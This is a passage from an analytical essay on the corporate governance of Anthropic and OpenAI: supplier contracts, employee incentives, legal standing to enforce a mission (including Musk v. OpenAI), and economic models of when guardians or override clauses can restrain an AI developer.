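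Microsoft gave up its exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products in 2026, according to *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026). But Microsoft has come to depend on OpenAI too. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of its revenue. A threat to withhold computing power would be less believable now, because Microsoft would lose so much by carrying it out. With that much revenue at stake, Microsoft would also care more if the Foundation's safety committee held back an important model.

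### What Anthropic owes its partners

Contracts matter more than shares for Anthropic's partners, because their Class N stock has no general voting rights. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) and KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* describe the main contract terms.

| Partner | Further funding | Condition | What Anthropic must pay |
|---|---|---|---|
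| Google | Up to $20 billion, reduced to $10 billion at the listing | Revenue targets and terms in computing contracts | At least about $114.5 billion by July 2033 |
| Amazon | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion | Milestones for computing capacity | At least $110 billion by April 2036 |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion in loans | Only for rent on its chips | About $125.2 billion over a five-year lease |

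Google's funding terms bear most directly on a decision to delay a model, because Google can defer funding if Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months falls below a target. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets, but a long delay could make it miss one. Outsiders cannot tell how long that delay would have to be, because Anthropic redacted the figures in the public contract. According to Rijo, the filing's exhibits include the trust and founder agreements, so the public can read more about the Trust's formal powers than about the revenue target that might make those powers costly to use.

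At present, the deferral would hardly force the Trust's directors to release a dangerous model. Google bought about $10 billion of stock alongside the public offering, which was half of the promised funding, so only the other $10 billion could be deferred. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, and Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand before them.

The minimum payments are a bigger constraint. Anthropic must make up the difference if it spends less than it promised with Google or Amazon, and it has a similar minimum of $44.9 billion with Microsoft. It can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. If the board paused a model for six months, Anthropic would still owe the payments. By Zinner's account, about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, so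 roughly $35 billion would fall due in half a year.

Anthropic could afford that, because its cash and the proceeds of the listing come to almost $250 billion, enough to cover commitments at this rate for more than three years even with no revenue. But the commitments total roughly $900 billion over the longer term, and most of that will have to come from customers or new investors. A guardian would therefore find it much harder to slow the company down for years than to impose a pause.

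A more flexible contract would help a guardian. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the computing capacity is running. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. A board that paused development could cancel to save money, but SpaceXAI could also cancel and take away computing power that Anthropic needs, without breaching the contract.

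### The Broadcom loans and the caps on ownership

Broadcom, a chip designer, is both a supplier and a lender to Anthropic, and it will lease equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary. The loans can cover part of the rent, but Anthropic never receives them as cash. Rijo reports interest of 9% a year, or 13% on loans issued during a "Breach Period". On $10 billion of loans, the higher rate would add roughly $400 million a year in interest.

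Anthropic warned in its filing that some defaults could make a substantial part of its lease payments due at once and also limit its use of the loans to cover them. It acknowledged that Broadcom's two roles create "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect Anthropic's access to computing power. A guardian's decision to delay a model would not itself be a default, but it could make one more likely if revenue fell far enough. Given the company's present cash, that is unlikely to happen soon.

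Outside lenders now depend on the same rent. In October 2026, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley announced $63 billion of financing for a new entity that will buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) adds that Broadcom is supporting the equipment's residual value, up to the amount of the senior loans. Broadcom could lose money if Anthropic returned the equipment and nobody else wanted it, so it has a reason to renegotiate with a struggling Anthropic before demanding what it is owed.

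The contracts also cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps do not protect a guardian against a dominant investor. The 12% cap prevented some of Amazon's older loans to Anthropic from converting into shares, yet Amazon owned 14.6% after the listing. It presumably waived the cap, unless the contract counts the shares differently.

### How a partner can press without a vote

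A guardian can replace a company's directors, but the company is still bound by its existing contracts. It must keep paying for computing power and needs its suppliers' agreement to change the terms. Suppose directors chosen by the Trust wanted to halve Anthropic's use of computing power for a year. No partner could vote against this, but Google and Amazon could refuse to reduce the minimum payments.

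Cutting off computing power is the most dramatic threat, but among the least believable for these two companies. A supplier that did so in breach of contract could free Anthropic from its spending commitment and lose tens of billions of dollars of business. Smaller threats are easier to carry out. Google can lawfully defer money when Anthropic misses a revenue target, and any supplier can give a rival priority when selling new capacity. Anthropic expects to pay another $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, partly to Google. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing power than it has already ordered.

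Partners may also want a release for business reasons of their own. Google, Amazon and Microsoft buy Anthropic's models for their own use or for their products, so a delay could lose them customers as well as reduce the value of their shares. Zinner cautions that holding these contractual rights does not show that any supplier has used them as pressure. If one did, it would probably do so in a private negotiation, and the directors might describe the result as an ordinary commercial decision.

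### What employees stand to lose

OpenAI pays its staff partly in shares that have no public market, so they have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. The price has risen quickly. *OpenAI asks for money and demands fealty* (Wood, 2024) reports that a sale in April 2023 valued the company at just under $30 billion and that a sale by employees in February 2024 valued it at $80 billion, although heise online gives $86 billion for the second sale. By October 2024 the valuation was $157 billion, and the company was planning another offer to staff. Ignoring dilution, shares worth $1 million in April 2023 were worth more than $5 million 18 months later.

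An employee in that position has a good reason to want the company to carry on much as before. The share sale that was pending when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman went through after his return. OpenAI's lawyers later denied that money had motivated the staff who demanded his reinstatement. One former employee who signed their letter called the denial a lie, recalling that people had "millions of dollars on the line", but added that many had also thought the company would die otherwise. The two motives are hard to separate, because either wanting to save OpenAI for its mission or wanting to sell shares would have led an employee to sign the letter.

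The recapitalization removed the cap on returns, which had been 100 times the original value for the earliest holders, so OpenAI's employees can now gain more. A guardian that gives up revenue may therefore cost them more than before.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists 23.6 million shares, worth about $2 billion at the offer price, for sale by existing shareholders in the public offering. These sellers were not necessarily employees, and the sum is tiny compared with the company's value of well over a trillion dollars. Employees probably still hold most of their wealth in company shares.

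### Does a public market loosen the tie?

A stock market listing lets employees sell their shares without depending on the company's leaders. In 2023, a leadership crisis at OpenAI threatened the only share sale available to its staff, which united them behind the person most likely to rescue the sale. With a listing, Anthropic's employees can sell their shares once any restrictions have expired and invest the money elsewhere.

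An employee with $5 million in shares would lose $1 million if the Trust's directors delayed a model and the price fell by 20%. If she had already sold four fifths of her shares, she would lose only $200,000 and could more easily support the delay. She could also more easily resign in protest, whether against the directors or against a reckless release.

Public trading can also strengthen the tie. Employees of a private company may not learn how a decision affected the value of their shares until the next funding round, whereas a public price falls within minutes, where every colleague can see it. Employees also tend to receive their shares over several years, so those who have sold all the shares they hold may still be due more. Anthropic's listing probably makes a repeat of OpenAI's five-day crisis a little less likely, since employees don't have a particular share sale to save, but it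 may make a long and costly delay harder to sustain. Its shares have traded only since November, which is too short a time to test either prediction.

### When staff press for the mission

Employees do not always put financial interests ahead of safety. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." That September, Mira Murati and two senior researchers announced their departures, amid reports of a clash between the product and safety teams. OpenAI denied that it was giving safety a lower priority.

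These departures had little visible effect on investors, who completed the $6.6 billion funding round a week after Murati's announcement. Axios thought OpenAI's shift towards products had attracted investors and probably also contributed to the exodus of long-serving employees.

The contrast with 2023 suggests that timing and coordination matter at least as much as motive. The staff who wanted Altman back threatened to leave together, whereas those who left over safety went a few at a time, so OpenAI could replace them. Former employees had more success in 2025, when they took their case against the restructuring to the attorneys general, who could delay or block it regardless of what current staff thought.

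At Anthropic, leaving in protest could also change who votes on the Trust's future. Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a rival. The stock earns nothing, so losing it would not deter anyone from leaving, but each cautious employee who joined a competitor would lose one way to stop the founders from overriding the Trust.

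## Who can enforce a mission in court

A supplier can sue Anthropic over a missed payment, but far fewer people can sue a developer for neglecting its mission. A court first decides whether the plaintiff has standing, meaning a legal right to bring that kind of claim. If the plaintiff lacks standing, the court dismisses the case without deciding whether the company broke a rule.

| Possible enforcer | At OpenAI | At Anthropic |
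|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Yes, for the nonprofit's beneficiaries | Probably not, since the Trust is not a charity |
| Stockholders | Those with at least 2% of OpenAI Group | Those with about $2 million of shares |
| The guardian | Yes, as a large stockholder | Over its own rights, but not alone over the balance of profit and mission |
| Donors | Possibly | There are none |
| The public | No | No |

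### Attorneys general and a charity's insiders

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware can go to court on behalf of the people it is supposed to benefit. They don't need to own shares or get the company's permission. In 2025 their review helped keep the nonprofit in control without a trial.

But an attorney general can also choose not to sue, or agree to looser terms. Jesse Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list on the stock market at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreement. The public would then depend on those two elected officials to refuse.

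California law lets a few insiders sue over self-dealing. Self-dealing is a transaction in which a charity's director has a material financial interest, unless one of the law's exceptions applies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), a ruling in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, lists who can sue: the charity, a member acting in its name, a director, an officer, or anyone to whom the attorney general grants "relator" status, which is permission to bring the case. The attorney general must also be a party.

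Musk and Shivon Zilis failed this test. Both were former members of the nonprofit, and the attorney general had not answered their request for relator status. A single dissenting director of the Foundation, such as Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano, might therefore be able to sue, even though a co-founder who gave millions could not. That could matter because several directors' companies do business with OpenAI.

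### Stockholders, with or without votes

Only stockholders can sue over how the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) balance profit and mission. The Delaware Code requires the plaintiffs to together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares when they sue. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

An earlier version of the rule, the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), mentioned only derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf. The current version covers any lawsuit, so small stockholders cannot avoid the minimum shareholding by claiming harm to themselves instead.

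Anthropic's listing greatly reduced the value of the stock a plaintiff must hold to bring such a suit. At the company's $965 billion valuation in May 2026, a 2% holding would have been worth about $19 billion. Since November, about 24,000 shares have been enough, worth about $2 million at the offer price of $83. OpenAI Group is still private, so a plaintiff there needs 2% of the stock. That would be worth about $18 billion, since the value of the Foundation's stake suggests the whole company is worth roughly $900 billion.

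The 2% minimum counts all shares, whether or not they carry votes. Amazon and Google could therefore sue Anthropic's directors, and so could the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which has about 5% of the company and no general vote. Anthropic's Trust would need a co-plaintiff with enough shares, because its single Class T share is far less than 2% of the stock and has almost no investment value. The OpenAI Foundation easily meets the minimum, but nine of its 11 directors sit on the board they would be suing.

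A group that cares about AI safety could buy $2 million of Anthropic stock to gain the right to sue. It would have to buy before the decision it objected to, because Delaware normally requires the plaintiff in a derivative suit to have owned stock at the time. But an investor could also sue, claiming that the directors had given the mission too much weight by delaying a profitable model, and far more stockholders are likely to have that complaint.

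### How judges treat the balance

In either suit, the judge would apply the lenient test that protects a PBC's directors. The judge would ask whether the decision was informed, disinterested and minimally sensible, without deciding whether the board struck the right balance.

A plaintiff would therefore do better to challenge how the board decided. If directors approved a model without asking for its safety test results, they would struggle to show that the decision was informed. If the directors read alarming results, discussed them for a day and released the model anyway, they would probably win. Proving a conflict of interest is also difficult, because owning the company's stock alone does not create one.

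Directors who lose in court may not have to pay damages. Delaware lets a company's charter protect them from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under the PBC rules, failing to balance the mission against other interests doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose, unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. The useful remedy is a court order that stops or reverses the decision. A company that wanted its directors to worry more about the mission could write a stricter rule into its charter.

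Plaintiffs also need evidence. A PBC must report to its stockholders at least every two years on its goals for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, and its results. It does not have to share the report with anyone else unless its charter or bylaws require it. Two years is a long time in AI, and a general report may contain little about a particular release.

Delaware has had PBCs since 2013, but court decisions about the balance their directors must strike are extremely rare, and no well-known case has held directors liable for failing to strike it. This may be partly because many PBCs are private companies whose investors knew what they were buying. The high minimum shareholding needed to sue and the lenient test for directors' decisions also give lawyers little reason to bring cases. With so few rulings, nobody can confidently predict how a judge would treat evidence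 about the risks of an AI model.

OpenAI Group's duty to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues is even less tested. It might be easier to enforce, because directors could not defend an unsafe release by pointing to revenue. A suit based on that charter provision might also be exempt from the 2% minimum, which applies to suits over balancing, but no court has decided this.

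### Suing Anthropic's trustees

Unlike an ordinary trust, a purpose trust like Anthropic's has no beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees break its terms, so somebody else needs that right. Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's outside lawyers who helped design the Trust, wrote in 2023 that the Trust Agreement gives that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough share of Anthropic for long enough, but they did not say what percentage or how long.

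Letting investors take the trustees to court can look like a way to disempower them. The trustees' job is to ensure that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission, so an investor who lost money because of them could accuse them of neglecting profit. Even a weak case could take up months of their time and make their successors more timid. The lawyers' description of who can enforce the mission mentions equity but not votes, so Amazon and Google might qualify even though they have no general vote.

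The right to enforce a trust can also be an ordinary remedy against trustees who break the rules. Enforcing a trust means making the trustees follow its terms, not changing them. If a trustee secretly took money from a competitor, or the trustees refused for years to fill their seats on the board, somebody should be able to take them to court. Delaware's statute on purpose trusts allows the trust agreement to name who can do so, and the lawyers presented this right, along with the trustees' one-year terms, as a form of accountability.

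The second reading fits the lawyers' description better. They separately discussed the stockholders' power to change the Trust, which required a supermajority. Investors who wanted to overrule a lawful decision would have had little use for a suit in which they had to prove that the trustees had broken the agreement. Courts also usually give trustees considerable latitude when an agreement leaves a matter to their judgement.

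The first reading still has some force because of who the enforcers are. Investors are unlikely to sue trustees for being too lenient with a profitable company. Anthropic's board would normally decide whether the company sues, and the trustees choose most of the board's members, so the company is a doubtful check on them as well. A charity or university with no stake in Anthropic would be a more even-handed enforcer. The Trust Agreement may have changed since 2023, and the terms that matter most are the percentage, the holding period and whether a court can remove a trustee at an enforcer's request.

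### Musk v. OpenAI

Donors often cannot enforce the purpose of their gifts. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* explains that even a written gift agreement can be hard to enforce, and that donors do not always have standing. Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, had no such agreement and relied mainly on emails.

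Musk sued OpenAI in August 2024. By November, Zilis and Musk's company xAI had joined the complaint, which contained 26 claims. The plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI's conversion until a trial, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused on March 4, 2025. The main question about the mission was whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, a binding obligation to use the money for a particular charitable purpose.

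Musk's best evidence included a September 2017 exchange in which he told the other founders he would stop funding OpenAI unless they firmly committed to keeping it a nonprofit, and Sam Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. But OpenAI had evidence that Musk had considered turning it into a for-profit himself. The judge thought Musk's chance of winning was "a toss-up", which was too low for an injunction. Fortune (2025) reported that legal experts were also divided on whether Musk's gifts had created a trust.

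The rest of her reasoning was better for Musk. She wrote that preventing a breach would be in the public interest if there was a trust. She also wrote that using the public's money to pay for a nonprofit's conversion would cause serious and irreparable harm (charity donors get tax deductions, so the public bears part of the cost). For the purposes of that motion, she accepted that Musk had standing as a settlor, the person who creates a trust. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford Law School took her to mean that "there might well be a charitable trust", according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025).

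In January 2026 the judge refused to dismiss Musk's case against OpenAI. OpenAI had argued that Musk could not enforce any conditions because he had donated through an intermediary. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) quotes her reply that accepting this argument would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts". She also cited a private 2017 note in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a "b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie."

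Musk dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial, leaving claims of breach of charitable trust and of unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had unfairly profited at his expense. He wanted Altman and Brockman removed, the for-profit business dismantled, and up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit, according to Michigan Public (2026).

On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. The Free Press Journal reports that the deadline was three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. So the jury presumably thought that Musk knew, or should have known, of the grounds for his main claim by August 2021. The verdict was only advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge accepted it the same day.

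Nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises, or whether those promises were binding. The jury also did not decide the claim that Microsoft had assisted a breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its staff for a rival (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, told the Daily Journal that the evidence of a breach was "quite strong" and that he would appeal. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the lawsuit a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor.

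Fortune (2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal could be difficult. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, such as when a person learned something. There is no sign yet of a ruling on appeal. By July, Musk had turned to his antitrust claims, which the judge had put on hold, and had won an order that might lead to a hearing on them (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*). Those claims concern competition and would not settle whether a founding mission is enforceable.

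The verdict shows that a donor can have trouble timing a lawsuit when a developer changes its structure gradually. OpenAI moved away from its original form over several years, through the for-profit subsidiary of 2019, Microsoft's investments and the recapitalization of 2025. A donor who sues over the first small step may have little proof of harm, but may miss the deadline for suing by waiting for better proof. Someone else with standing, such as an attorney general, could still bring a case, and a court might treat a later step as a new breach.

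The rulings before the verdict are more encouraging for donors, because they allowed Musk to reach trial without a written gift agreement. But they came from a single trial judge, whose decisions do not bind other courts. Musk was also an unusual donor, because he could afford years of litigation and owned a competitor. In February 2025 he and a group of other buyers offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets, and the judge said the offer undermined his claim of irreparable harm. A donor without a rival business would have no competitive motive to sue, but probably much less money for lawyers. A signed agreement stating the gift's purpose and who could enforce it would have helped any donor more than Musk's emails helped him.

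### Could a court act in time?

The judge considered the charitable trust claim urgent and offered a trial in the fall of 2025. She later set the trial for March 2026, according to Law360's *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*, but it began at the end of April.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Musk sues |
| March 2025 | The judge refuses a preliminary injunction |
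| October 2025 | OpenAI completes its recapitalization |
| April 2026 | The trial begins |
| May 2026 | The jury finds the claims too late |

The trial, which was meant to be fast, therefore started six months after OpenAI finished the main transaction that Musk wanted to prevent. If he had won, the judge would have had to consider unwinding a company into which investors had since put well over $100 billion, which courts are reluctant to do.

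A preliminary injunction is quicker, but the decision on Musk's request took about three months. A plaintiff in federal court generally has to show that they will probably win, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours them, and that the order is in the public interest. In California's federal courts, serious questions about the merits can be enough if the balance of hardship strongly favours the plaintiff. Delaware's Court of Chancery, where many disputes about Anthropic's or OpenAI Group's governance would go, can move faster than most courts. In 2022 it scheduled a trial over Musk's purchase of Twitter for about three months after Twitter sued. A judge can also issue a temporary restraining order within days, but it lasts only until a fuller hearing.

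Suppose Anthropic's board approves a model for release in ten days, and a stockholder with $2 million of shares believes the directors ignored worrying test results. To get a court order stopping the release, she would need documents that the company holds and experts who could explain them to a judge with no background in AI. She might also have to post security to cover the company's losses if the order proved mistaken. For a model expected to earn $1 billion a month, the security could be far more than she owns.

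Irreparable harm would be easier to prove if the company planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. A judge might be more willing to wait for a full hearing if the model ran on the company's own servers, since the company could switch it off. Either case would be difficult because the stockholder would still have to overcome the law's protection for directors.

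Courts can resolve questions such as who holds a board seat much more quickly. Under section 225 of Delaware's corporation law, any stockholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery to decide whether an election or removal was valid. The $2 million minimum does not apply, so the Trust's one share is enough. If Anthropic refused to seat a director the Trust had elected, the judge could decide the case by reading the charter and checking the vote, without deciding whether any model was dangerous.

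The OpenAI Foundation's contractual right to approve safety decisions should also be fairly easy to enforce if the wording is clear and the Foundation's board is willing to sue. If managers released a model after the safety committee had refused approval, the Foundation would have to show only that its approval was required and that it had refused.

Delay usually hurts whichever side needs a court to act, as it hurt the directors of Ben & Jerry's. If OpenAI's safety committee withholds approval of a model and managers obey, the model stays unreleased while the managers try to persuade the committee or get a court to overrule it.

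## What legal and economic theory predicts about guardians and override clauses

Most disputes over a guardian's decision will end before any court rules on them, because one side expects to lose and gives way. Legal scholars and economists have tried to predict which side that will be. They broadly agree that legal control of an AI developer gives less power in practice than it appears to, but disagree about whether an override clause helps.

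### Too little or too much

Critics usually argue that guardians will do too little. A company can pay executives for raising profits, but it cannot easily pay anyone for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure that well. Guardians therefore gain nothing personally by holding out when founders, staff and investors all want them to give in.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, accept this criticism but add that guardians may also do too much. They call guardians "agents without principals", because guardians act for society and society cannot dismiss them. Guardians in that position can harm investors and provoke a backlash that defeats their own mission, a combination that Fried and Reiter call "double trouble" and think happened at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. On their account, a guardian that cost investors money but advanced its mission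 would be doing its job.

Fried and Reiter wrote before Anthropic's listing, when a supermajority of stockholders could apparently end the Trust, a power they call a kill switch. Zach Stein-Perlman had worried that this power would make the trustees timid even if nobody used it. Fried and Reiter think that this caution makes a guardian workable. Fried told Gioino that guardians can push a company in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far."

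The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from three companies. Fried and Reiter admit that Anthropic may have avoided a public crisis for other reasons, such as its youth or the people running it. OpenAI is also a poor example of a guardian with too much power. Its board's decision backfired because the directors could not enforce it, so one could equally conclude that they needed more power. The paper is mainly about the risk to investors, and it leaves open whether society is better off with guardians whom investors cannot remove.

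### The case against an override

An override clause deters a guardian from making decisions that those who can invoke the clause would dislike, and those are mostly the decisions a guardian exists to make. Managers will usually adopt a safety measure without being told to if it costs nothing. A guardian is needed when the measure is expensive, which is also when those who hold the override have most reason to dismiss the guardian. Fried and Reiter concede that the switch makes trustees more likely to do too little.

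They reply that investors would probably not use the switch if humanity were really at risk, and might fear public criticism or government intervention if they did. But this assumes that investors would recognise the danger. A worrying test result can usually be explained in more than one way, and people whose wealth depends on a release have a reason to prefer the comforting explanation. A guardian is most useful while the danger is still in doubt.

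Competition is a problem for guardians with or without an override clause. Fried and Reiter doubt that guardians at one or two developers do society much good, because other developers will take over any profitable work that a guardian stops. They cite a February 2026 report that Anthropic, which used to pause work on a model it classed as dangerous, would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable model.

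Legal and economic theory also predicts that few companies will choose a guardian whom investors cannot remove. Newer AI companies seem to fit this prediction. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati each started one after leaving OpenAI, and neither company has a guardian.

### Formal and real authority

A guardian can lose control of a decision without being overruled. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority from real authority, which is effective control over what happens and depends on who has the information. A superior who knows little about the options will often approve whatever a better-informed subordinate recommends.

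Suppose a board can work out the best option on its own in 20% of cases, while managers can do so in 90%. The board decides when it knows enough and otherwise follows the managers' advice if they have any. The managers effectively make 72% of the decisions (90% of the remaining 80%), though the board formally has the right to make them all.

Aghion and Tirole list conditions that give subordinates more real authority, including overloaded superiors, urgent decisions and having several superiors at once. AI developers meet most of them. Their guardians work part-time, and a serious alert may need an answer within minutes. Anthropic's managers answer to a board chosen partly by the Trust and partly by the founders, which may let them play one group off against the other.

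A guardian can gain real authority without a change to the charter by hiring its own technical staff and using its rights to information. But in Aghion and Tirole's theory, subordinates show more initiative when they have more real authority, so a guardian that re-examines everything may discourage the engineers who would have found the problems. Similarly, Fried told Gioino that needing the agreement of the Trust or its directors can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business.

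### Owners control assets, not people

Even with better information, OpenAI's board could not have forced employees to stay. Oliver Hart's *An economist's perspective on the theory of the firm* treats a firm as its nonhuman assets, such as machines, cash and client lists. Contracts never cover every situation, and an asset's owner may decide how to use it wherever the contract, custom and the law leave the matter open. Nobody owns the employees, so the owner of the assets has power over them mainly because they need those assets to do their work.

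This works well for a factory owner whose workers cannot easily find similar machines elsewhere, but it worked badly for OpenAI's nonprofit because the staff could find what they needed at Microsoft. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would effectively stop if Microsoft cut it off from its servers, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review.

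Soon after the crisis, the corporate law scholar Roberto Tallarita drew the same lesson in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). Reviewing the article for Jotwell, Matteo Gatti explains Tallarita's point that by hiring Altman and his team, Microsoft would in effect have bought OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Restrictions on a company do little if a rival can hire its people to work without those restrictions.

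A guardian is in a stronger position if the staff cannot work without something the guardian controls, such as secret model weights, a large cash reserve or a long-term supply of computing power. This position becomes stronger as AI models do more of the research, because the work then depends less on people who can resign.

### When should a guardian back down?

Suppose a guardian has dismissed a chief executive, and some of the staff and funding are about to leave for a rival. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the company's work was worth 20 points to the mission under the old chief executive and would be worth 40 under a more careful successor. The rival has no guardian, so the same work would be worth −40 if the whole company moved there. Each 1% of staff and funding that leaves takes 1% of the work with it, and everyone returns if the guardian reverses its decision.

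If a share *s* leaves and the guardian stands firm, the result is 40 × (1 − *s*) − 40 × *s*, or 40 − 80*s*. If the guardian backs down, the result is 20. The two results are equal when *s* is 25%, so if more than a quarter of the company would leave, even a guardian that cares only about the mission should take the chief executive back.

More generally, if the work is worth *a* under the old chief executive, *b* under the successor and *r* at the rival, the break-even share is (*b* − *a*) ÷ (*b* − *r*). If there were no rival and the people who left stopped doing this work, *r* would be 0 and the break-even share would rise from 25% to 50%. Fewer people would probably leave because they would have no similar job to go to.

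The formula also helps explain Helen Toner's remark that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. Suppose the work is harmful under the old chief executive, with a value of −30, and would have a value of 10 under the successor. If everyone left and nobody continued the work, the value would be 0, still better than −30, so the guardian should stand firm however many people leave. If a rival is ready to hire them, the guardian should back down once more than 80% would leave. At OpenAI, nearly everyone threatened to leave.

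### Adding an override

Now suppose investors can dismiss the guardian and will do so if a decision costs them more than 30% of the company's value. This loss includes forgone revenue and the part of the company that leaves. As in the first example, the work is worth 20 before the guardian acts and −40 at the rival.

| Decision | Value of the work if nobody leaves | Share that would leave | Break-even share | Investors' loss | Result |
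|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a model for three months | 30 | 2% | 14% | 7% | The decision stands |
| Close a risky research project | 25 | 10% | 8% | 15% | Departures prevent it |
| Dismiss the chief executive | 40 | 40% | 25% | 40% | Departures and the override would each prevent it |
| Cancel the most profitable model | 80 | 10% | 50% | 45% | Only the override prevents it |

Guardians avoid decisions that would do the mission little good compared with the number of staff they would drive away. Investors can use the override to stop decisions that would cost them a lot, however much good those decisions would do. They would stop the guardians from cancelling the profitable model, although cancelling it would do the mission the most good even after a tenth of the company had left.

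Fried and Reiter could answer that the guardian may be mistaken. Suppose the model was safe and useful, so that cancelling it would reduce the value of the work to 0. After the departures the result would be −4, a loss of 24 points. If the guardian was right, the result would be 68, a gain of 48. With these numbers, the override helps the mission only if the guardian is wrong more than two thirds of the time, so someone who thinks guardians are right about expensive decisions even half the time should not want an override.

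A cautious guardian might also compromise by releasing the model only to vetted customers. This might cost investors 20%, lead 5% of staff to quit and leave the mission about 30 points better off. Fried and Reiter would presumably say the switch was working as intended. But the compromise doesn't help if even limited use of the model is dangerous.

### If founders and employees hold the override

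When Fried and Reiter wrote their paper, each of Anthropic's seven founders owned slightly less than 2% of the company. They noted that founders willing to give up profit could make the switch harder for other investors to use. They expected a listing to weaken this protection by diluting the founders' shares. Instead, the listing gave the founders a majority of the general vote, and they and the employees now seem to hold the power to override the Trust.

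Trustees still have reason to be cautious, but about the founders and staff rather than outside investors. Cancelling the profitable model could cost outside investors 45% of their money, yet they could not overrule the Trust if the founders supported it. The switch therefore protects investors much less than Fried and Reiter assumed, though it still helps them when the founders and staff share their financial interests.

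One clear advantage of the change for the mission is that trustees who must think about an employee vote have a reason to find out what the staff believe before they act. OpenAI's directors failed to do this.

But the founders also run the company, and the Trust exists partly to restrain them. Employees may not be a reliable check either. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees and suppliers with large shareholdings "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as ordinary stockholders do but can also cripple the company by leaving or withholding computing power. The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic weakened their stockholders and left these more dangerous groups unchecked. On that view, Anthropic has now given a formal vote to employees, one of the groups most dangerous to its trustees.

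This view may underestimate how differently people behave when they vote. The chapter draws on a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about "amoral drift", the tendency of companies to abandon social commitments under market pressure. In a takeover, a stockholder who would prefer a responsible company may still sell to an irresponsible buyer, since one person's shares will not decide the outcome. Similarly, an employee who accepts a generous offer from a rival gets the higher salary for certain, while her departure alone hardly affects the mission. But a single vote hardly affects the voter's own wealth, so she can more easily vote with her conscience.

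So the employees' vote could go either way. It matters most for decisions such as cancelling the profitable model, where only 10% of employees would leave but 60% might vote with the founders.

### What would make a decision hold

In the example of the dismissed chief executive, 40% of the staff would leave, but the guardian can tolerate losing only 25%. The decision will hold if the guardian can persuade enough people to stay or can tolerate losing more of them.

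Explaining the decision early should persuade more employees to stay, because each employee's choice depends on what the others seem likely to do. If most will leave only when they expect half their colleagues to go, almost nobody or almost everybody could leave, and the first few days may decide which. A guardian that needs to act by surprise can still write its explanation in advance and publish it with the announcement. It also needs a respected executive who has agreed beforehand to defend the decision in public. If these steps halved departures to 20%, the dismissal would stand.

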